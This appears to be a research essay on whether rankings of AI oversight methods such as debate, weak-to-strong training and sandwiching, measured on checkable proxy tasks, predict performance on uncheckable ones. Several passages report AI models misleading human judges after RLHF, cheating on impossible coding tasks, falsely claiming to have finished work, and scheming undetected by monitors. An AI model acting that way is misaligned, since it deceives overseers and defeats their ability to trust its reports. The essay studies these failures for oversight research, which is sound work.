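# Do rankings of AI oversight methods on checkable tasks predict how the methods do on tasks nobody can check?

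## Oversight methods, checkable tasks, and three ways a result can carry over

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task. It arises because developers shape today's chat assistants largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and further training makes the highly rated kind more common. RLHF depends on raters who can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, where no reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run.

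Milder versions of the problem can already be measured. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks, and the rate at which the judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that panels of three raters judged 62.5% of 3,957 safety-relevant items correctly, compared with 65.3% for an AI model alone, though the researchers had kept only tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

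Both experiments measured error rates against gold labels, which are answers that researchers trust as correct. A task is checkable if gold labels exist for it or someone could produce them at reasonable cost, and uncheckable if no person or test can reliably tell whether an output is right. An oversight method is a procedure by which a weaker supervisor, either a person or a smaller model, judges or trains a stronger AI system. Researchers develop these methods for uncheckable tasks but have to measure them on checkable substitutes, called proxy tasks.

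Researchers choose proxy tasks that are easy to check. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks and included eight datasets in their suite, requiring, among other things, that at least 90% of a benchmark's labels be accurate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming contests and grid puzzles because correctness is easiest to measure there. They leave open whether their result holds in domains without a programmatic check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) classes tasks in such domains as fuzzy. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the case for any of these methods rests on experiments with proxies.

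### The main families of methods

In weak-to-strong training, a small model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a much larger model trains on those labels. Burns and colleagues hope that the larger model already represents the task well, so that the flawed labels can bring out its ability without passing on the errors.

Easy-to-hard training means training a model only on problems that people can label reliably, then testing it on harder ones. For instance, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on high-school science and maths questions and tested them on college questions. In a variant from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), an evaluator learns to grade easy problems and is then used to select or reward solutions to hard ones.

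Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels and tries to draw out what a model already represents as true. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The labels must also follow simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be right.

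In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, which picks one. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares both methods with a judge that answers the question unaided. In its consultancy experiments, the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

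With AI assistance, a person still gives the verdict, but the AI changes what they see beforehand. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critic models to point out problems in model-written code. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people checking facts various mixtures of evidence, reasoning and verdicts from an AI fact-checker.

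Debate and assistance produce a judgement, whereas weak-to-strong training, easy-to-hard training and unsupervised elicitation produce a trained model. The final score for all of them is agreement with gold labels, even for unsupervised elicitation, which uses no gold labels in training.

### Sandwiching

Comparing such different procedures requires an experimental design that works however the supervisor does the job. Ajeya Cotra proposed one in 2021, called sandwiching, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried it out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experimenter chooses a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts score the result only at the end.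 In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians then grade the advice.

The supervisor, like people overseeing a superhuman system would, has a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no sure way of knowing which of its answers are right, but the experimenter can check them. Bowman and colleagues intend repeated rounds of sandwiching to lead eventually to methods that work on the first attempt, without correction from experts.

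Their own experiment simplified the design by replacing the experts with the answer keys of two existing tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long stories, which participants had five minutes to answer. People who could chat with the model answered 75.4% of the MMLU questions and 76.8% of the QuALITY questions correctly. The model at its best scored 65.6% and 66.9%, and people alone scored 57.2% and 48.6%.

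The design relies on labels in two ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, whereas a supervisor on an uncheckable task gets no such feedback. This feedback seems to have mattered little here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. The researchers also dropped one of the five participants in each group because that person did better unaided than the model did, and a sandwiching experiment needs a supervisor who knows less than the model.

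### Performance gap recovered

For weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues introduced a score that many later experiments have adopted, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on gold labels − weak supervisor)

Each term is a score, usually accuracy, on the same test questions. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% right, the student trained on its labels gets 70%, and the same large model trained on gold labels gets 80%. The student closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as the model trained on gold labels. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, they typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. They recovered nearly 80% after adding a term to the training objective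 that rewards confident predictions.

Nobody can compute PGR on an uncheckable task, because scoring all three terms in its formula requires gold labels. Two of the terms also need gold labels for training. Burns and colleagues mostly fine-tuned the weak supervisor on them, and the model that sets the ceiling learns from them by definition. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people will have no ground truth for tasks they cannot evaluate, and they use gold labels for the sake of the experiment.

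PGR hides the size of the gap. Accuracies of 78, 79 and 80% also give 0.5, although the method gains only one point. Within one task and with one pair of models, PGR ranks methods in the same order as accuracy, because the supervisor and the ceiling are the same for every method. Across tasks, a point of accuracy raises PGR more where the gap is narrow, so a method can have the best average PGR without having the best average accuracy.

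The fraction also depends on the baseline. Hase and colleagues use a similar fraction for easy-to-hard training, but they measure from the large model's accuracy before any training, because a large untrained model may already beat a small trained one. If the large model in the example above scored 68% before training, the student would have recovered (70 − 68) / (80 − 68), or about 0.17 of the gap.

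### What might carry over

Take an invented result. On a set of two-choice maths questions a judge reaches 60% accuracy alone, 70% with consultancy and 75% with debate. Someone who means to use debate on an uncheckable task could draw three different conclusions:

- The absolute score carries over. Judges will be right about 75% of the time there as well.
- The gain over a baseline carries over. Debate will add about 15 points to whatever the judge can do alone.
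- The order carries over. Debate will do better than consultancy, and consultancy better than no help, by some unknown margin.

If every absolute score carries over, so do the gains, and if the gains carry over, so does the order. The reverse is not true. Suppose that on a second set of questions the same judge scores 50% alone, 52% with consultancy and 53% with debate. The order is the same, but debate's score has dropped by 22 points and its gain has shrunk from 15 points to 3. Random guessing would get 50% of two-choice questions right, so both methods have lost nearly all their value. The order would still be enough to choose debate over consultancy, but it would be a poor reason to rely on the verdicts.

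In image recognition, rankings have largely carried over from one test to another. ImageNet is a benchmark on which programs name the object in a photograph, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews attempts to repeat its results with new data. On two newer image collections, scores fell sharply, but the ranking of models stayed stable. When experts allowed several correct labels per image, the relative gains between models shrank, but the order again largely held. In one comparison in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the top eleven models were within about 1.5 points of one another on the original test, and none moved more than one place on the new one. However, these studies ranked image classifiers, not oversight methods, and researchers had trusted labels for both tests in every comparison.

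### When the order flips

A simple decomposition shows what has to be true for an order to survive a change of task:

score = task effect + method effect + method-by-task interaction

The task effect is how hard the task is for every method alike. The method effect is how good a method is on average across tasks. The interaction is whatever a particular method gains or loses on a particular task beyond those two. Subtract method B's score from method A's on the same task and the task effect cancels:

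A's score − B's score = difference in method effects + difference in interactions

So difficulty that affects all methods equally cannot change their order. The order flips on a task when the interactions favour the generally weaker method by more than the difference in method effects. In the invented example below, the task effects are 70 for task 1 and 55 for task 2, and the method effects are +2 for A and −2 for B. The interaction favours A on task 1 and B on task 2 by the same number of points.

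| Size of interaction | Task | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 73 | 67 | A |
| 1 point | 2 | 56 | 54 | A |
| 3 points | 1 | 75 | 65 | A |
| 3 points | 2 | 54 | 56 | B |

In the last row A scores 55 + 2 − 3 = 54 and B scores 55 − 2 + 3 = 56. B wins because the 6-point interaction in its favor outweighs A's general advantage of 4 points. The averages don't show this reversal, because A averages 64.5 and B 60.5 whatever the size of the interaction. A wide margin on the proxy isn't much reassurance by itself either. If task 1 is the checkable one, A leads there by 10 points in the case where the order flips and by only 6 in the case where it holds. Results on one task aren't enough to tell whether a method is good in general or just suits that task.

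Interactions of this kind occur in real experiments. Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short reason. Averaged over all their data, accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But it rose by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness, and fell by 26.3 points on a fact-checking set. They warn that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of either change, but the method effect is close to zero and the interactions are very large. In weak-to-strong training, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two techniques that had done well on chat data to maths and code in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. One worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on code, where the large model's unaided predictions, which the technique relied on, were much weaker.

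With more than two methods an order can change partway, and researchers need a number for how far. The usual choice is a rank correlation, here Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four methods A, B, C and D make six pairs. If task 1 ranks them A, B, C, D and task 2 ranks them A, C, B, D, only B and C have switched order, and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. If task 2 instead ranks them D, A, B, C, three pairs switch and tau is 0. Tau ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

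Tau treats all pairs alike, which may not suit someone who only wants the best method. Swapping A and B gives the same 0.67 as swapping B and C, but it changes the winner. High values are also more likely to arise by chance when the list is short. Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those reach 0.67 or more against any given ranking, so two unrelated tasks would show that much agreement one time in six.

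## The case that rankings on checkable tasks are a usable guide

People who defend using checkable tasks as proxies usually claim only that the ranking of methods carries over to tasks nobody can check. Developers will have to choose some oversight method for those tasks, and a method that has done well on many checkable tasks seems more likely to work than one that has done badly.

### A wind tunnel for oversight

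Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) make the argument most directly in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They study reward models, which score a model's answers in place of human raters during RLHF. A developer could train a reward model only on instructions where people can judge the answers with confidence, such as a request for a healthy grocery list, and hope that it also judges answers to a request for major advances in AI safety research. Almost by definition, it would be hard to check whether it does. Clymer and colleagues propose predicting this from how reward models handle loosely similar changes of task where people can check the results. For example, if a reward model trained on simple maths questions also judges university-level answers correctly, it is more likely to judge answers to even harder instructions correctly.

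They compare this to aerospace engineers testing parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before flight. A wind tunnel is useful if it reproduces what makes parts fail, even if it doesn't look like the sky. Clymer and colleagues built 69 pairs of training and test data, with the two sets in each pair differing in some respect. In some pairs, the test questions are harder, meaning fewer English speakers could evaluate the answers. In others, the reward model learns to tell poor answers from worse ones and then has to choose between good ones, much as people might train a system on answers they understand and rely on it for answers they don't. Other pairs test for specific faults, such as favouring an answer that disobeys the instruction when the user has offered $100 for disobeying.

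The comparison with aircraft design is too favourable to the method in one respect. Aircraft designers have a theory of how airflow around a small model relates to airflow around a full-size wing, and they can check it against planes that have flown, but nothing comparable exists for reward models. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgement, so techniques that help there may not help once models know more than people do. They did find partial support for extrapolating, since smaller models mostly failed on the same changes of task as a larger one (correlations of 0.74 to 0.95), though the largest was only about ten times the size of the smallest.

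### What a good test task needs

A language model can help people evaluate an answer by writing a critique of it or by answering their questions as a chat assistant. To find out which helps more, Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, wants test tasks with three properties. They should come from the real world, so that the result is about something people care about. They should be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, since otherwise people wouldn't need the help. They should also have some ground truth that shows whether the help worked. But he points out that a real task people can't evaluate usually has no ground truth.

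He gets around this by creating the ground truth. An experimenter takes an AI system's answer to a real question and adds a flaw that people would struggle to find. Nobody has to know how good the original answer was, because the altered version is almost certainly worse. Evaluators then see one version at random, with or without AI assistance, and try to find the flaw. Leike and his co-workers tried this on summaries. People who could read model-written critiques found more flaws in the altered summaries, and also in unaltered ones written by people and by AI.

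Leike considers this more general than sandwiching, since for some tasks there will eventually be no experts whose judgement the experimenter can trust. Its weakness is that the inserted flaws may not resemble the mistakes that models make by themselves. An audience member at the 2023 talk pointed out that an evaluator might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of errors, and in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) still called natural-looking flaws difficult to produce. He gave the example of a critic model that OpenAI trained on inserted bugs, which became much better at finding inserted bugs. When people used it to judge model-written programs that had passed or failed real tests, they did better on average than people without it. The ranking may well have carried over from inserted bugs to this test, which was closer to real use, but the difference was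 too small to rule out chance.

Leike argues that the search should continue because a developer without labels for the target task can still get evidence from other tasks that people can supervise, and can use AI systems to help with the supervision. He also sets a nearer target than overseeing a vastly superhuman system. He wants a system, perhaps slightly more capable than people, that can do alignment research and that people can trust enough to let it help align later systems. If that is the goal, a ranking has to hold only slightly beyond the tasks people can check. Each further step would need its own evidence, but by then developers would have better tools for getting it.

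### The elicitation argument

Leike's 2024 talk describes the problem as elicitation, which means getting a model to use its full capabilities on a task. If that is what an oversight method does, the lack of an answer key matters less than it first appears to. A strong model has learned from an enormous amount of text and may already represent whether a statement is true or whether an answer follows an instruction. Clymer and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, which uses far less data, draws on concepts a language model already has rather than teaching it new ones. In that case, a training method succeeds if it makes the model's output depend on the right representation. The researcher uses the answer key only afterwards, to score the result, so a method that is better at finding the right representation should be better whether or not anyone has a key.

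Clymer and colleagues build this idea into a measure:

elicitation = accuracy after training on a different task / best accuracy after training on the target task

Suppose a reward model trained on maths gets 72% of history questions right, and the same model trained on history gets 90%. Elicitation is 72 / 90, or 0.8. This measure assumes that the model could have scored 90% all along and that the method is responsible for the shortfall. Clymer and colleagues name several ways this could be wrong. Training on history may teach the model something new, or the model may exploit accidental cues in the history data. Even a high score doesn't show that the model has a general notion of following instructions.

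That last problem is the most serious for the argument. On a checkable task, the true answer and the answer a well-informed person would give are nearly always the same, so a method that makes the model report either will score well. On an uncheckable task the two can differ, and the method's score on the checkable task doesn't show which one it makes the model report. The argument is also of little help with debate or AI-written critiques, where the verdict depends on whether the judge can follow what the stronger system tells them. For those methods, Leike also assumes that evaluating an answer is generally easier than producing it. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. He accepts that there are exceptions, and he doesn't know how to tell reliably which tasks a person with an assistant can judge.

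A critic could object that this argument covers only models that underperform, whereas the worrying case is a model that deliberately misleads its supervisors. Leike answers that solving elicitation would solve much of deception too. Developers use models as monitors, and if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to hide, a monitor whose full ability has been elicited should catch an agent of similar size. He also argues that a model putting all its ability into the assigned task has none left for plotting, though he concedes that it could behave well almost always and misbehave on rare occasions. Developers could also deliberately train a model to deceive and test whether their defences catch it. The monitoring argument is the strongest of these, but it assumes that the monitor isn't itself deceptive.

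Wen and colleagues go further and argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would make it possible to work up to problems that cannot be scored. Most alignment research has no automatic score, but weak-to-strong training does, because PGR can be computed for every attempt. Their reasoning seems to be that, with a general solution, people could train a strong model on their own flawed judgements of research, get a much better judge than themselves, and use it on problems where no test exists.

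This argument depends on the solution being general. Doing well on one dataset doesn't establish that, as Wen and colleagues' method that failed on code showed. They recommend developing methods on several domains and then testing them on entirely new datasets. They don't say they have the general solution yet, so their claim is best read as a reason to care about weak-to-strong training.

### What happened with image classifiers

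These are reasons a ranking might carry over, but whether rankings actually do is an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from image classification. Most of it predates today's language models and is best treated as historical evidence.

The experiment in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* was a repetition. The researchers went back to the original sources of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten kinds of object, and collected new test images by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but old accuracy predicted new accuracy well:

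CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so a model that led by 5 points on the old CIFAR-10 test led by about 8.5 points on the new one. This was surprising because researchers had been tuning models on the old test images for years. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points on the new images and a much older network lost 11, the opposite of what we would expect if later models had merely adapted to quirks of the old images. The researchers who built the new tests attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Models with nearly equal scores did change places. In one ImageNet comparison, the model ranked fourth on the old test came first on the new one and the old leader came third, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the old test.

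In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this holds for larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared accuracy on data like the training data with accuracy on data that differed from it. They rescaled both accuracies to suit percentages close to 0 or 100, then fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled accuracy on the differing data that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

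| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected images, same ten labels | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images drawn from ImageNet, same ten labels | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | Newly collected images | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Photos from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
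| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On the data where Miller and colleagues tested this, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. Models seem to differ mainly in one general quality on these tasks. In the decomposition above, the method effects are large and the interactions are small.

Both experiments kept the old labels in the new test, but Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, removed that similarity too. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but deliberately chose different categories. Software, rather than people, matched web images to categories by their captions, so many labels were wrong. The researchers trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet (2012) to much more recent designs,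 giving each the same tuning budget. They already knew how the architectures ranked on ImageNet, so they fixed the tuning rules beforehand to prevent themselves from adjusting a model until it landed in the expected place.

The nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but each architecture's proportional improvement over AlexNet was nearly the same on both datasets (a correlation of 0.99). Of the image studies, this one is closest to the question about oversight methods because it carried over recipes for building models rather than finished models, and an oversight method is also a recipe that someone will have to apply afresh to new material. However, the nine architectures were milestones from a decade of progress, so their order is easier to preserve than that of rival oversight methods, which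 often differ by only a few points.

### Where the order broke down

Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumour tissue in slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another, where staining and imaging differed. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one, so the familiar scores were almost no help in picking the best model for the new hospital.

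The relationship can also weaken at the top of the rankings, where developers choose. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' original ImageNet scores with their scores on improved labels. The two were closely correlated among the weaker half of models, but less closely among the best ones.

Later work suggests that the image record is too flattering. Salaudeen and three co-authors (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular test sets leave out the most harmful changes, those where a shortcut that worked in training stops working, so a model that relies on the shortcut looks as good as one that doesn't. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling unlike examples can produce the straight-line relationship between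 accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, and that this relationship can disappear within coherent subsets of the same test data.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes what may be the most relevant exception for oversight. Wrong labels, combined with features irrelevant to the answer, can reverse the usual relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. Weak-to-strong training uses wrong labels by design. Wrong labels alone aren't enough to cause a reversal, since ImageNot's labels were full of errors and the models' ranking held.

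Rankings of language models similarly become less reliable as the new task moves away from the old one. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), rewording benchmark questions lowered most models' scores but left the rankings largely intact. However, *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, found that natural rewordings changed the scores of seven small models enough to distort a leaderboard. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models on summarising legal texts with three versions of the prompt. The rankings had a mean Kendall's tau of 0.683, and the strong and weak groups stayed apart while models within each group changed places. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on tests of common sense with rankings on the tasks those tests are supposed to predict. Models typically moved six or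 seven places, and the top three had little overlap.

### Models with labels, methods without

Even if rankings of image classifiers always carried over, the studies would still have ranked models on labelled tasks, not supervision methods on unlabelled ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, in its August 2026 revision, argues that a benchmark score, together with standard statistical assumptions, supports a claim about new examples from the same source, but that a claim about other tasks needs its own assumptions and evidence. Salaudeen and Hardt likewise warn against assuming that their result extends to other uses of benchmarks. It is also unclear why rankings carry over in the cases where they do. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats that as an open question, and if nobody knows the cause, nobody can check whether it is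 also present in oversight.

Supporters can answer part of this. The image researchers used labels to find out that the ranking had held, but the labels did not cause it to hold. The classifiers would have given the same answers on the new test images even if nobody had labeled them. ImageNot also found that the ranking can hold even when the training labels are quite bad. Any direct test of transfer needs tasks where someone can score the results, so rejecting this evidence because it relies on labels means rejecting all possible direct evidence. A developer who did that would still have to choose a method, with less information.

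The part about models and methods is harder to answer. The differences between classifiers nearly fall on one scale, which may be why they are so stable. Oversight methods depend on different things, such as a judge who can follow an argument, a weak supervisor whose mistakes are scattered, or a strong model whose unaided guesses are good, and a new task can remove one of these while leaving the others in place. The point about the answer key holds only if being uncheckable makes no other difference to how methods perform on a task. If the features that stop people from checking a task also change the kind of mistakes a supervisor makes, or the kind a model can make without being caught, the ranking could change too.

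## The case that checkable tasks differ systematically from the tasks that matter

Sceptics about proxy tasks think that the features that stop people from checking a task also change the mistakes supervisors and models make on it. Their argument starts with how tasks get gold labels.

Labelled tasks are mostly short, because writing answers for longer tasks takes more work. They also tend to be settled questions, because experts have to agree on the answers. Where a test replaces the experts, the tasks tend to be ones where trying out an answer is quick and harmless, such as running a program on known inputs. By contrast, deciding whether several months of experiments show that a new AI system is safe to release is long work. Competent people disagree about what the experiments imply, and releasing the system to find out would be slow and risky. The task has no gold label for much the same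 reasons that people want an oversight method for it. Checkable tasks are therefore a biased sample, and the bias concerns features that probably affect how well oversight works.

Quality control can make checkable tasks differ even more from the tasks that matter. Suppose nearly all careful people make the same mistake on a question. If nobody notices, the mistake goes into the answer key, and a method that answers correctly loses a point. If somebody notices, they may correct the key, which produces a very useful test question, or they may drop the question as troublesome. A benchmark builder who keeps only questions on which annotators agree will keep this one with the wrong answer.

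Testing on more datasets doesn't remove the bias. In terms of the earlier decomposition, what an experimenter sees is:

average lead of A over B on checkable tasks = difference in method effects + average difference in interactions on checkable tasks

Adding datasets reduces the part of the last term that comes from luck. If method A does better on checkable tasks because they are checkable, that advantage stays in the average no matter how many checkable datasets the experimenter adds.

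The bias matters here only if it affects some methods more than others. In an invented example, one method asks five people to judge separately whether an answer is right and takes the majority view. The other gives a single person an AI assistant that finds relevant evidence. Each person alone judges correctly 70% of the time, and the assistant raises that to 78%. If the five people's mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and voting does better. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the assistant does better. The tasks in the two cases could have the same length, subject and average difficulty, and differ only in whether people's errors are unrelated or systematic. Systematic errors lean in a consistent direction, so adding more judgements doesn't average them out. People can learn from being corrected on checkable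 tasks, so there is some reason to expect more systematic error on tasks where nobody ever corrects them.

### Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, and each generation of agents helps to establish that the next is safe to deploy. The end product is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue in detail that, because of systematic errors, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

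Bowkis and colleagues divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph, though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. This class is narrower than uncheckable tasks, which also include tasks where people guess.

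Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI models write well because people can judge writing, so developers could train models on that judgement directly. This is a simpler explanation than the idea that training on checkable tasks spreads to fuzzy ones. If they are right, a method's success at supervising essays gives little reason to expect success on tasks where the judges themselves are consistently wrong.

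Bowkis and colleagues single out two such tasks in the safety assessment. The first is working out what a measurement implies. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they test its honesty in artificial settings or study smaller models, then judge how far the results apply to the powerful system in real use. The second is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a system is safe and all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. As an illustration, suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten papers fail together whenever it is, the chance is one in ten.

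Most experiments on debate or AI assistance leave out this second task. Each question has its own answer, which the experimenter scores separately, so nobody has to combine uncertain and related judgements into one estimate. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing oversight protocol does this satisfactorily. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, where combining the parts is straightforward. A ranking from experiments that score each question separately therefore can't show which method combines uncertain and related judgements best.

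Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent could name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested, and a reviewer might not think to look for that. In both cases, checkable tasks measure how well a supervisor finds ordinary mistakes, which is a poor guide to how well they find the remaining ones.

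There is some evidence that models cheat and misreport their work more on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) likewise reports, from the writer's own experience, that models oversell their work and hide its problems mostly on larger and harder tasks. Both support the claim that easy proxies under-represent these failures. They are weaker evidence about uncheckable tasks, since the experimenters could tell that the models were cheating.

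### What a proxy would have to satisfy

If people can't reliably judge the true task, they can train an agent on an easier one and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task a training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look alike, and learning to predict the results may teach the agent a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests.

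For the proxy to be good enough, they say, three things must hold:

- Performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task.
- This link survives the move from training to actual use.
- The agent's performance also survives that move.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to deployment, because developers can keep training an agent on data from deployment. But that training needs a trustworthy signal in the new data, and on the true task the signal is the flawed human judgement that made a proxy necessary.

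These are conditions for trusting a trained agent. A developer who only wants to rank oversight methods needs less, which strengthens the case for proxies. The link between the proxy and the true task can be weak, as long as it is about equally weak for every method compared. But confirming this requires scores for several methods on the true task, and nobody has those scores.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict the result, or get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps with an oversight method. The second route works for checking an AI agent, but it becomes circular when researchers are testing a ranking of oversight methods. If they used debate to produce the reference answers and then found that debate agreed with those answers best, they would learn very little. Using a different method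 to produce the reference answers avoids the worst of this, but only if its errors are unrelated to those of the methods being ranked.

### Why errors might go uncorrected

Science has always involved judgements that nobody could check at the time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues say that physics progressed despite such mistakes because later work exposed them, but that this correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology.

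A developer choosing an oversight method for ordinary work can start with the one that ranks highest on proxy tasks, see how it does, and switch if necessary. In alignment research, the evidence that a method doesn't work may come from the failure it was meant to prevent. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, so the method used for that assessment has to work the first time.

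The argument from missing feedback is strong for a small class of decisions where errors are both hidden and disastrous. Many uncheckable tasks fall outside that class. Nobody can fully check a long legal memorandum or a large codebase on the day it arrives, but mistakes in them often surface later and do tolerable harm. A developer who chose the wrong method would then have a reason to change it, so for these tasks a proxy ranking only has to be a sensible starting point.

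### Whether honesty carries over

The elicitation argument left open whether a method makes a model report what is true or what a well-informed person would say, since both score well on checkable tasks. Paul Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, explains why training might produce the second. He supposes that a developer trains a model on questions people can answer reliably. The model might learn to answer honestly, which he calls the intended policy. It might instead learn to do whatever earns a high score, such as predicting what a person would answer, which he calls the instrumental policy.

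Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. First, if the training answers contain predictable human errors, a model that reproduces them scores higher than one that doesn't. Second, a model that already predicts people as part of its other work can reuse that ability, whereas honest reporting may require it to learn a new translation from its own representations into human language.

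The first reason also shows how a proxy could rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose 5% of a test's gold labels are wrong, and the errors are ones people usually make. A method that made a fully knowledgeable model perfectly honest would score 95%, while one that made it imitate people perfectly would score 100%.

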